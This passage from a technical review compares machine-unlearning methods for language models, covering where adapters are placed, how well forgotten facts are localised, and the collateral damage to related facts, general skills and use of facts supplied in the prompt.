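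A more basic problem is that the researchers don't explain in the main text how they defined paths for multiple-choice questions. The method's definition requires a preplan position and an earlier anchor, both in the model's answer, and a single-letter answer can't contain both. The researchers must have applied the definition to a longer stretch of text, perhaps including the question and its options.

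This matters because the options contain the correct answer. If the selected edges ran between technical terms in the question and the options, suppressing them could stop the model from processing the prompt correctly. Accuracy would then fall because in-context retrieval failed, even if the model could still recall the relevant biology from its weights.

The stable MMLU score has a similar problem. MMLU questions about history or law contain few hazardous terms, so the filter may have found few anchors in them and therefore few edges to suppress. The score would then barely change, however important the selected edges were. A more demanding test would use harmless biology questions with vocabulary similar to that of the hazardous ones, and suppress the same number of edges in both sets.

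## Does it matter which weights the adapters change?

Attention Shifting trains adapters on the query and key projections, while ADU trains them on all four attention projections. Other methods change the feed-forward blocks instead. All of these methods are meant to suppress parametric recall, but the weights they change are also used for other functions, including in-context retrieval.

### What each projection changes

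If an adapter adds $\Delta_Q$ to the query projection, the match score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ becomes

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\frac{(x_i\Delta_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The same $\Delta_Q$ acts on every token of every text, sensitive or not. It leaves a query unchanged only if $x_i$ has no component in the few directions the adapter responds to. A name in a forget-set question and the same name in a harmless document start from the same embedding. Training can make the adapter treat them differently only to the extent that earlier layers have mixed different context into their vectors.

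Changing the query at position $i$ alters one row of the attention map, which describes how that position matches all earlier tokens. Changing the key at position $j$ alters one column, which describes how all later positions match that token. Adapters on both projections also add the term $(x_i\Delta_Q)(x_j\Delta_K)^\top$ to the numerator. This term is large only if both tokens have components in the directions the adapters respond to, so using both adapters can in principle target a link between two kinds of token more precisely than using either alone.

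Changing the queries or keys to alter one attention weight also alters others in the same row, because the weights must add up to one. If an adapter lowers the first of three match scores from 2 to 0 and the other two scores stay at 0, the other two weights each rise from 0.11 to 0.33, and the head copies about three times as much from those tokens.

An adapter on the value projection avoids this problem. It can shrink what the head copies from the first token and leave the other two contributions unchanged. The change still applies to every text, and it alters the input to later layers, so attention there may shift. An adapter on the output projection acts later, after the head has summed the contributions from its tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so changing one key or value head affects all four.

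### Placements within attention

Tan and colleagues compared five placements for the Attention Shifting adapters:

| Projections with adapters | Accuracy on forgotten facts | Accuracy on retained facts | Adapter size | Extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and K | −98.8% | −1.6% | 33.6 MB | 0 |
| Q | −87.6% | −0.9% | 16.8 MB | 2 |
| K | −89.7% | −1.2% | 16.8 MB | 3 |
| V | −97.9% | −1.8% | 16.8 MB | 2 |
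| O | −58.2% | −20.4% | 16.8 MB | 13 |

The paper doesn't name the model or dataset for this comparison. The comparison probably used Llama-2-7B on TOFU, because that model's adapters have 16.8 million parameters, which take 33.6 MB at two bytes each.

Adapters on the value weights produced almost as much forgetting as adapters on the query and key weights together, with half the parameters. The 0.9-point gap is too small to rank them, because results seem to vary by several points between experiments. Tan and colleagues elsewhere report a 94.6% fall on forgotten facts and a 4.1% fall on other knowledge for what appears to be the same default setup.

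It is surprising that the value adapters succeed if the losses were the same in every row. Attention Shifting trains attention maps, and a value adapter cannot change the map in its own layer. It can only change what the layer adds to the residual stream, which then alters the maps in later layers. Tan and colleagues suggest that redundancy among heads and the smoothing effect of the residual stream let small changes to the values have a large effect without harming fluency.

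They don't explain why the output projection did so badly. One possible reason is that a value adapter receives each token's full vector separately, while an output adapter receives only the mixtures that the heads have made. The output adapters also needed 13 more passes through the data than the query and key adapters, and this extra training may have caused some of the damage.

Placement can also affect forgetting and retention differently. In the SIEVE experiments on vision-language models, suppressing keys and suppressing values produced similar forgetting on multiple-choice questions, but suppressing keys damaged written answers about retained facts far more. Neither comparison measures in-context retrieval separately, although changing the query or key projections could plausibly harm it.

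### Attention or feed-forward blocks?

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) found that attention weights were a poor choice for adapters. The experiments used GPT-Neo-125M and memorised web text from the Training Data Extraction Challenge. Each forget set had 32 passages of 200 tokens, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

Unlearning counted as successful if, within 20 epochs, two scores fell below the model's scores on text it had never seen. One score measured how many ten-token sequences the model's output shared with the original passage, and the other measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. Rank-32 adapters on the query and value projections failed this test. Adapters on the feed-forward blocks succeeded much more often, and also did better than adapters on all four attention projections.

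The feed-forward adapters had the advantage of being larger. GPT-Neo-125M has 768-dimensional vectors and 3,072 hidden units per feed-forward block, so adapters on Q and V have 98,304 parameters per layer, while adapters on the two feed-forward matrices have 245,760. But adapters on all four attention projections have 196,608, which is 80% as many as the feed-forward adapters, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

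Cha and colleagues tested both gradient ascent with a retain loss and their own IHL, which is

$$L=1+p(\text{true token})-\max_{v\ne\text{true}}p(v)$$

If the true token has a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely token has 0.2, the loss is 1.5. If training changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.5. The loss cannot go below zero, so it avoids the runaway training that gradient ascent can cause.

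Even with this loss, training low-rank adapters harmed the model more than training all its weights. For GPT-Neo-125M, full training raised perplexity on general text only from 17.8 to 18.1, but rank-16 adapters on Q, V and the feed-forward blocks raised it to 32.9. Cha and colleagues reduced the damage by initializing the adapters differently. They used squared gradients to estimate how important each weight was for the forget set relative to the retain set. They then built the initial adapter from the most important part of each matrix and subtracted the same part from the frozen weights, so that the model initially behaved as before. With this change, perplexity rose only to 24.0, and training took 6.0 epochs on average instead of 11.4.

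Different losses may explain why the poor result for attention adapters seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' findings. Attention Shifting directly trains the attention maps, which the query and key projections produce. Cha and colleagues' losses act on the predicted tokens, so training can change whichever available weights most easily lower the correct token's probability. If the model relies heavily on its feed-forward blocks to reproduce the memorised text, adapters there have an advantage.

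The model and data could also matter. A model with 7 billion parameters has many more heads that could redirect information than one with 125 million, and facts learned in a short final round of fine-tuning may be easier to suppress than text memorised in pretraining. But these differences can't explain everything, because Tan and colleagues also made GPT-Neo-125M forget 32 passages from the same web-text collection. Their standard was looser, requiring only that the ten-token score fall to 5% or less. In the main adapter experiments by Cha and colleagues, average scores after unlearning were below 2%, and next-token accuracy had to fall as well. Cha and colleagues also paired queries with values, not with keys. A fair test would train adapters in both placements with both losses and stop at the same standard.

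The result in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) is harder to reconcile with Attention Shifting. In Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM-135M, changing the query and key projections harmed retained performance so much that the paper recommends leaving them out. The value and output projections were better candidates, but the most effective target was a matrix in the feed-forward block. These models use gated blocks, which compute

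$$\big(f(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

where $f$ is a non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The gate matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ controls how strongly each hidden unit responds, and changing it worked best for unlearning. Attention Shifting may avoid the damage from query and key changes because its second loss trains the attention maps on retain-set text, which directly opposes unwanted changes there.

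Feed-forward adapters may have more influence on a model than attention adapters, whatever the task. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) studied adapters trained to improve reasoning. Removing all attention adapters lowered performance, but the model still did better than the original. Removing all feed-forward adapters lowered performance much more, and on one of three tasks the model did worse than the original.

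### Changing the lookup or the extraction

Unlearning methods can differ in which stage of factual recall they change, as well as in whether they change attention or feed-forward blocks. In the account by Geva and colleagues, early feed-forward blocks look up facts and add them to the subject's vector, and later components extract the answer. A method can change the lookup, the extraction or both.

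In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to train, to test whether the choice affects how thoroughly a model forgets. Output tracing selects components that strongly affect the final answer when their activations are altered. The other method selects the feed-forward blocks that perform the lookup, whether or not they write to the output directly.

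For facts about athletes, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. In Gemma-7B, an open Google model, the classifiers improved sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they treated the feed-forward blocks in those layers as the lookup stage. For more varied facts from CounterFact, they first found the components that wrote the answer directly, then the feed-forward blocks that influenced the answer through those components.

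In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B to say that 16 athletes played golf, and gave Gemma-2-9B new answers for 16 CounterFact facts. These are the percentages of original answers the models still gave, with MMLU accuracy after the athlete edits in the last column:

| Weights trained | Athletes, original prompt | Athletes, multiple choice | CounterFact, multiple choice | MMLU |
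|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tracing (attribution patching) | 44.7 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 61.2 |
| Output tracing (causal tracing) | 58.6 | 94.5 | 48.1 | 61.3 |
| Lookup blocks | 0.1 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.1 | 16.6 | 39.0 | 57.4 |
| Random components | 88.3 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 61.4 |
| All weights | 35.4 | 15.5 | 41.1 | 57.3 |

None of the six versions of the model still gave the old answer on the original CounterFact prompts. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, the model chose the old answer 94.4% of the time after edits guided by attribution patching, but only about as often as random guessing would after edits to the lookup blocks.

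When all feed-forward blocks were trained, the forgetting also carried over to multiple-choice questions. Compared with training the lookup blocks, the main disadvantage was a loss of general ability. For the athletes, the old answer remained in 16.6% of cases, against 10.8% for the lookup blocks, and the MMLU score was 3.7 points lower. As in ADU's random-heads test, careful selection reduced the damage to other abilities, but here training a random set of components caused very little forgetting.

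A later version of the paper tests how easily the original facts return. The researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy in models edited using output tracing, but only about 20% in models edited at the lookup blocks.

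These two figures come from one task. Relearning was too easy when the edit covered every athlete in a sport, and too hard for the CounterFact facts, whichever weights the researchers had trained. But the classifier results support the figures. After edits guided by output tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so those edits had mostly left the lookup intact.

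Guo and colleagues argue that output tracing tends to select the components that extract an answer, including attention heads. The model can extract the answer through other heads when the question format changes, and a little retraining can repair the original ones. This is a serious concern for methods that weaken attention edges, since these edges carry out the extraction.

However, the experiments don't show that attention is the wrong target. The highest relearning rates also occurred when the researchers applied causal tracing to feed-forward blocks alone, so choosing the right type of block was not enough. They found that some attention heads after layer 2 in Gemma-7B affected how well the classifiers could identify an athlete's sport. These heads might be part of the lookup, but the researchers trained only feed-forward blocks.

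### Does finding the right weights help?

Doubts about localisation began with knowledge editing, where Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that causal tracing is a poor guide to which weights to edit, even if it correctly shows which activations carry a fact. Guo and colleagues reply that the result depends on how the weights are localised, because output tracing did badly in their tests and targeting lookup blocks did well.

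A stricter test is to plant the knowledge in known weights, so that errors in localisation can't affect the result. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. Its "value vector" is the fixed vector that each hidden unit adds to the residual stream, and is unrelated to the value projection in attention.

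Lee and colleagues first trained all of each model's weights on 180 of TOFU's invented authors. Then they chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those vectors on the other 20 authors. Finally, they made the model forget the 20 authors by changing either the vectors trained on them or an equal number of vectors elsewhere.

The choice of which weights to change made no significant difference. In comparisons with four forget losses and five random seeds, every p-value was above 0.3. With NPO in Llama, for example, a combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 after changing the right vectors and 0.625 after changing the wrong ones. The average gap on this score was never more than 0.018, so the lack of significance doesn't seem to come only from having few runs.

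They then tried a more direct method, training each feed-forward block to produce the same output as in the model that had never learned about the 20 authors. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the right ones. Evidently, many different weights can learn to cancel the effect of the planted facts.

In this experiment, changing the wrong vectors can only suppress the facts, because the weights that changed when the model learned them stay the same. The scores measure only the model's outputs, so they don't show whether training has erased the facts or just suppressed them. Changing the right vectors could therefore still affect how easily the facts come back.

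Lee and colleagues did not test attention weights, because they assumed that feed-forward blocks store most facts. They also trained without a retain set, whereas Attention Shifting and ADU both use one. When Model Utility had fallen by 5%, the Forget Quality scores still showed a large difference from the ideal model, so unlearning was far from complete with either choice of weights.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that knowing which weights store the information helps unlearning somewhat. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on details about six groups of invented people. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The eligible weights included attention and feed-forward weights but excluded the last two layers.

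After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues checked how well the size and direction of each weight's change identified the weights that had learned the details. A score of 1 means perfect targeting and 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored only 0.515, compared with 0.915 for a method that was given the right weights, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well.

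The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then repeatedly questioned them about the people whose details they had been trained to forget. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no more resistant than SimNPO on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. The two methods also use different losses, so part of the advantage on email addresses may not come from the choice of weights. Training an equally large random set of weights with the same loss would show whether the choice of weights matters.

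The importance of location may also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and changed only the model. With all three algorithms tested, models that represented the forget-set and retain-set knowledge more separately balanced forgetting and retention better. If two facts share most of their representation, it might not be possible to change one without the other, even with a perfect map of the weights. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about location as only one input to the choice of intervention.

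### Choosing a layer for each answer

The experiments on planted facts use one set of weights for the whole forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that the best layer for unlearning varies from one answer token to the next. They used two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all of TOFU's authors and the other on all but the 10 to be forgotten. While the second model processed a question about one of those 10, they replaced its vector at the final position with the first model's vector from the same layer.

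On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. With the replacement vector, it reached 100%. A vector from the very end of the network is guaranteed to work, so the informative result is how early the replacement begins to work, which varied widely between tokens.

Kim and colleagues describe the model as forming the answer before this point and reading it out afterward. They conclude that unlearning should change only the first stage, because the second model could read out facts it had not been trained on. "Forming" is broader than the lookup in Guo and colleagues' work, since it covers everything needed to get the answer to the final position, including extraction by attention heads.

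In practice, nobody has a model trained without the forget set, so TULIP estimates the boundary from the original model. It converts the final position's vector at each layer into token scores and finds the earliest layer from which the correct token stays in first place. The forget loss is the square of the cosine similarity between the vector $h$ at that layer, after normalisation, and the output direction $w_t$ of the correct token:

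$$L_F=\left(\frac{h\cdot w_t}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to the boundary, but within those layers it favours neither attention nor feed-forward weights. A retain loss keeps the vectors for other text close to their original values at every layer.

With 10 authors to forget, TULIP's average Forget Quality was 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next best method. Its utility score of 0.94 matched the best alternative. Moving the loss a few layers before or after the estimated boundary lowered Forget Quality, and no single fixed layer did as well.

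The choice of layers explains only part of TULIP's forgetting. When Kim and colleagues applied other methods' losses at TULIP's layers, Forget Quality rose from 0.39 to 0.55 for NPO and from 0.09 to 0.39 for RMU, while TULIP scored 0.997 in the same single-run comparison. Forget Quality improved for all four methods tested, and utility improved for three. Utility rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for NPO and from 0.80 to 0.94 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, but fell slightly, from 0.942 to 0.937, for RMU, which already acted on a single middle layer. Restricting changes to the layers before the boundary apparently protects general abilities even when it doesn't produce complete forgetting.

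The results on hazardous knowledge are less convincing. In Zephyr-7B, TULIP lowered biology accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0% and MMLU from 58.9% to 52.8%. This was the lowest biology accuracy in Kim and colleagues' comparison, but Zare Zade and colleagues had reported 31.2% on biology and 57.0% on MMLU with RMU on the same base model. Compressing the weights to 4 bits also weakened TULIP's forgetting, lowering its Forget Quality on TOFU from 0.89 to 0.30.

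### Deciding at the time of the question

TULIP chooses layers separately only during training. Its weight changes then apply to every text, like those of an ordinary adapter. Causal Routing makes the choice while the model processes a question, and it doesn't change the original weights.

Prenkaj and colleagues first record the output of the last four layers on forget-set text. They select the numbers in the residual-stream vector that vary most from one example to the next, which they describe as neurons. A small network at each of these layers then reads the current vector and multiplies each selected number by a gate between 0 and 1. The training objective pushes the average gate towards 0 on forget-set text and towards 1 on retain-set text:

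$$L=\bar w_{\text{forget}}+\lambda(\bar w_{\text{retain}}-1)^2$$

In tests on TOFU with four models, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on forget-set text and 0.79 to 0.85 on retain-set text. With $\lambda=1$, the best value for gates that couldn't distinguish the two would be 0.5 for both, so these gates clearly responded to the input. But they still weakened the selected numbers by about a fifth on retain-set text, which should have been unaffected.

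Gating randomly chosen numbers left the models close to their original state. This differs sharply from Lee and colleagues' result, but the interventions aren't equivalent. A gate can only shrink an existing number, whereas training a random set of weights can produce a new signal that cancels the old one. Numbers that vary a lot also tend to be large, so closing random gates probably removes much less from the residual stream than closing as many selected ones. A control with equally large numbers would better test whether the selected ones are specific to the forgotten facts.

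Restricting the gates to fewer numbers did not reliably make the intervention less damaging. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, selecting the top 1% instead of the top 5% lowered Model Utility from 0.38 to 0.08. Prenkaj and colleagues suggest that the remaining gates close more tightly to compensate.

On questions about 20 real people, Causal Routing cut Phi-3-mini's average ROUGE-L on the forgotten facts from 0.532 to 0.048. On prompts designed to extract the facts, it scored 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. The model's MMLU score fell modestly, and it became slightly more vulnerable to attacks that try to identify its training data. The knowledge remains in the frozen weights, although Prenkaj and colleagues describe it as gone, and anyone who can remove the gates gets the original model back.

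## What other knowledge and abilities are damaged?

In several unlearning experiments, a careful choice of weights did more to protect a model's other abilities than to improve forgetting. How well protected those abilities look depends on what the researchers test. Suppose a model has unlearned the birthplace of Evelyn Desmet, one of TOFU's invented authors. Four other things could suffer:

| What may suffer | Example of a test |
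|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Ask where another invented author was born |
| The same name in a harmless context | Ask for a translation of "Evelyn Desmet thanked the audience" |
| General skills | Set exam questions and grade-school maths problems |
| Reading from the prompt | State that Desmet was born in Brussels, then ask for the birthplace |

Neighbouring facts are a matter of parametric recall, and reading from the prompt is in-context retrieval. The other two tests can involve both.

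### Neighbouring facts

When unlearning makes a model less likely to write "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the model could also lose some of its grasp of the word "capital", or its tendency to write a noun after "is". In 2025, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reported that making a model unlearn France's capital also made it unlearn Italy's, about 75% as strongly.

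The effect was generally a bit stronger for countries closer to France, and very weak in languages with a different alphabet. The model did not become less likely to name Paris as the capital of Italy, as it should have if training had simply suppressed the word "Paris". The team tentatively suggests that training mainly damages the model's processing of the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence.

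Gradients show how this can happen. Let $g_F$ and $g_I$ be the gradients of the loss on the French and Italian facts. After a small gradient ascent step on France, the loss on Italy rises by this fraction of the rise on France:

$$\frac{g_F\cdot g_I}{\lVert g_F\rVert^2}$$

In a model with three weights, both facts might use the first, only France the second, and only Italy the third. If the loss gradients are $g_F=(3,1,0)$ and $g_I=(2.5,0,1)$, a small step along $g_F$ raises the loss on Italy by 7.5/10, or 75%, as much as the loss on France. Changing only the second weight would not affect Italy, but at the same learning rate it would raise the loss on France by only a tenth as much.

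Some of these shared weights are likely in attention heads. The two prompts differ only in the name of the country, so the same heads probably help extract both answers. Geva and colleagues found GPT-2 heads that extract answers to many different queries, and some relation heads promote countries in general. Weakening such a head to remove one fact also weakens it for many others. But the experiment with capitals doesn't separate the effects of attention and feed-forward blocks, so it's unclear how much of the 75% comes from shared heads.

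Most methods try to repair this damage by training on a retain set. MUDMAN argues that it is better to avoid it, because repair takes a lot of compute and misses some of the damage. Its Disruption Masking changes a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain-set gradient have the same sign. With Italy in the retain set, this would block the change to the shared weight in the example above. In the paper's tests, projecting the unlearning gradient at right angles to the retain-set gradient helped less.

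### Questions that ask why

The type of question also matters. Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAAT* that "why" questions make up only 1.2% of TOFU and 0.06% of CounterFact, so a method could fail on all of them and its score would barely change. Their benchmark, 5WBENCH, has 1,000 questions each for who, what, when, where and why. They teach a model the answers through adapters, make it forget half of them, and test parametric recall on 100 forgotten and 100 retained questions of each type.

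These are percentages for Llama-3.2-3B, with the other four types averaged:

| Method | "Why": forgotten | "Why": retained | Other types: forgotten | Other types: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 44 | 78 | 61 | 47 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drift on the retain set | 22 | 93 | 37 | 64 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 72 | 42 | 79 | 34 |
| MAAT | 63 | 65 | 81 | 73 |

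With every method in the table, the model forgot a smaller share of the "why" answers than of the others. These answers average 40 tokens, compared with 4 to 11 for the other types, and 44% of them involve several steps of reasoning. Yagnik and colleagues think the forgetting signal is too diluted over such a long answer. They found no sign that the model encodes these facts in different layers.

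It's less clear that "why" answers are always the hardest to forget without loss. MAAT did worst on them by both measures, but gradient ascent retained far more "why" answers than others, probably because it had changed them less. The baselines also look weak. A model trained only on the retain set kept just 35% of the retained answers overall, which suggests unfavourable settings.

MAAT starts with gradient ascent but removes the part of each update that would damage performance on the retain set. It then zeroes the parts of the feed-forward adapters that respond most to the forget set, subtracts the directions most associated with the forgotten facts, and repairs the remaining damage with further training.

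Yagnik and colleagues left the attention adapters out of the zeroing step because including them reduced retention too much in a smaller test. Including them at a ratio of only 1% raised forgetting from 43% to 70% but cut retention from 90% to 54%. The full method, which leaves them alone and subtracts the forget-set directions instead, reached almost the same forgetting, 71%, with 76% retention.

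### The same terms in a harmless context

*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* claims that ADU causes fewer side effects in harmless contexts. But its main results cover other TOFU authors and general benchmarks, not harmless uses of the suppressed terms.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses a more relevant test, with 2,595 pairs of requests. Each pair has a hazardous request and a harmless one from the same field. For example, the hazardous request might involve exploiting a software flaw, and the harmless one might involve checking that a patch has fixed it.

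Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) trains adapters by gradient ascent on hazardous text, but stops them from responding to directions that harmless requests use heavily. It first runs harmless requests through the model and records the vector $h$ that enters a chosen weight matrix at each token. It then computes the average of $hh^\top$, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which these vectors are largest. OBU puts enough of these eigenvectors into a matrix $V$ to cover 95% of the vectors' total squared length, and removes those directions from the adapter's input:

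$$h_{\text{out}}=Wh+\frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA\,(I-VV^\top)\,h$$

Here $k$ is the adapter's rank. As a two-dimensional example, suppose $V$ contains only the direction $(1,0)$. A harmless vector $(3,0)$ becomes $(0,0)$, so the adapter adds nothing. A hazardous vector $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$, so the adapter can still respond to its second component. The protection is exact only for vectors that lie entirely in the protected directions, and the remaining 5% of the harmless signal still reaches the adapter.

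Ronchetti put these adapters on the attention output projections in the last quarter of the layers. The protected directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions there, which left the adapters free to learn in the rest. In Qwen3.5-4B, compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while the model still complied with all 519 harmless test requests. In Gemma-3-4B, compliance with hazardous requests fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

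The perfect score on harmless requests is weak evidence that the projection prevents damage, because Qwen3.5-4B also scored 100% before unlearning and after training with an ordinary adapter without the projection. The score also measures whether the model complies, not whether its answers are correct.

When the prompt began with harmless questions and answers, compliance with a hazardous request fell strangely low with the ordinary adapter, to between 0% and 0.6%, compared with 10% to 16% for OBU. Ronchetti suggests that the ordinary adapter had disrupted the model's processing of those examples. If so, it damaged the model's ability to read the prompt, and the test of harmless requests did not detect that damage.

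OBU also left most of the hazardous knowledge in place. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on WMDP's cyberattack questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the adapter mainly taught the model to refuse. In IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on those questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3%. MMLU probably fell because the protected directions came from harmless requests in hazardous fields, not from the wide range of subjects in MMLU. When the protected directions covered 99% instead of 95%, the MMLU score rose to 43.3%, but cyberattack accuracy also rose, to 33.3%.

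### General skills

Broad benchmarks can miss severe damage close to the target. When Zare Zade and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget real people, they measured utility on comparable people as well as general performance. These are the results for methods that used the same retain loss:

| Method | Comparable people | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.4 | 63.8 | 75.5 |
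| Attention smoothing | 55.8 | 62.9 | 68.8 |
| DPO | 3.3 | 62.0 | 72.2 |
| NPO | 27.3 | 51.8 | 67.1 |

DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals to the original answers, lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. But the model's utility on people it should have remembered fell almost to zero. DPO would have seemed like one of the least damaging methods if tested only on MMLU and GSM8K.

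Smoothing lowered GSM8K by 6.7 points and MMLU by less than one. ADU also lowered GSM8K more than MMLU. Since masking retrieval heads disrupts step-by-step reasoning, the lower maths scores could reflect damage to in-context retrieval. But gradient ascent, which doesn't target attention, cut GSM8K to 24.0 and left MMLU at 58.4. Maths scores may instead fall because one wrong step can spoil a multi-step answer.

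### Using a forgotten fact from the prompt

A company might have to remove a customer's records from a model's weights but still want the model to answer questions when the customer supplies those records. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, Amazon and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2026) tested whether unlearned models can still do this.

They fine-tuned Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on TOFU and then made each model forget 10 authors. They asked each question first on its own, so the model had to recall the answer from its weights, and again with the original answer in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each response right or wrong, and agreed with a human on 97.5% of 120 sampled responses.

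All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using a fact supplied in the prompt. On Gemma, the loss ranged from 15.5% to 100%. One prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but the model trained with NPO answered Tokyo, and the model trained with RMU wrote nonsense.

The remedy adds another loss during unlearning. For each forget-set question $q$ and a passage $c$ that contains the answer, it keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model:

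$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid q,c)\big)\big]$$

These are the shares of correct answers and the Model Utility scores, before and after adding this loss:

| Model and method | Question only (lower is better) | Fact in the prompt | Model Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
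| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

By the usual standards, RMU was the best method on Gemma, with complete forgetting and the highest utility of the three. Yet it answered no questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The names and facts in the forget set evidently trigger RMU's garbled activations even when they appear as context. NPO's penalty on an answer can also carry over to prompts that contain it. UNDIAL did less damage, possibly because it trains the model towards adjusted word probabilities instead of only penalising the old answer, but it also forgot less.

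The additional loss works on these prompts, though it slightly weakens forgetting with NPO. However, it trains the model on the same questions and passages as the main test, so the near-perfect scores may overstate how well the ability generalises. When Peng and colleagues replaced the short passages with longer, noisier ones, Gemma with RMU scored 0.605 with the additional loss and 0.010 without it. With five contradictory statements alongside the correct one, it scored 0.345. These tests are harder for any model, and the comparison doesn't include the original model, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error comes from unlearning.

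The problem also appeared in a dataset of invented sales contracts, where companies share contracts and facts are less independent than in TOFU. Peng and colleagues did not test long documents, multi-turn conversations or models above 8 billion parameters. None of their methods targets attention.

### Why attention methods are especially at risk

A model needs retrieval heads to read "Brussels" from a prompt, because these heads attend to the word and copy it. Attention Shifting trains every head to attend less to this kind of word. ADU weakens edges in the global heads, which probably include many of the retrieval heads. Its attention-preserving loss covers only local heads, so only ordinary training on the retain set protects the global ones.

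Attention smoothing could be particularly harmful in long texts. If a head's match score is 10 for the right token and 0 for 1,000 others, the right token normally gets about 96% of the attention. At a temperature of 2.3, which Zare Zade and colleagues used on TOFU, it gets only 7%. With 20 other tokens instead of 1,000, it would get 79% at the same temperature. But these figures apply to the smoothed teacher, and the student may not have this problem because it keeps its normal temperature.

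Some evidence suggests that unlearning changes how models use the prompt even when it doesn't target attention. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) identified the prompt words that mattered most to each answer. After successful unlearning, models lost focus on those words, such as "Scotland" in one question, but still focused on the key words in questions about facts they knew. The experiment concerns recall from the model's parameters, but losing focus on these words could also harm in-context retrieval if a model needs them to locate a passage in the prompt.

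No one seems to have published a test of whether a model can still use a forgotten fact given in the prompt, or retrieve information from long texts, after attention-based unlearning. The main results for ADU and attention smoothing include neither test. Tan and colleagues use two benchmarks that normally involve some reading, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a short passage) and PubMedQA (answering questions about medical abstracts), but neither is designed to test facts that the model has unlearned or retrieval over tens of thousands of tokens.

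The remedy from Peng and colleagues only adds a loss, so it could in principle be combined with attention methods. But if recalling a fact and reading it from the prompt depend on the same attention edges, the added loss and the unlearning loss would push those edges in opposite directions.

### A fair test of "no broad damage"

A method that hardly changes the model will always look harmless, as gradient ascent with the drift penalty did on the "why" questions. A fair test would run each method at several strengths, measure forgetting on questions that don't include the fact in the prompt, and compare the damage at strengths where the methods cause equal forgetting.

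Researchers don't agree on what to hold constant when comparing unlearning methods. In the comments on the progress report, one reader objected that better settings would have prevented most of the damage caused by a comparison method. A member of the team replied that those settings would also have made training much longer, and was unsure whether to fix the amount of computing, damage or forgetting. For developing methods, the team preferred to unlearn until damage reached a small limit, then see which method had caused the most forgetting. Full curves of damage against forgetting would serve both purposes, as long as the researchers also report how much computing each method used.

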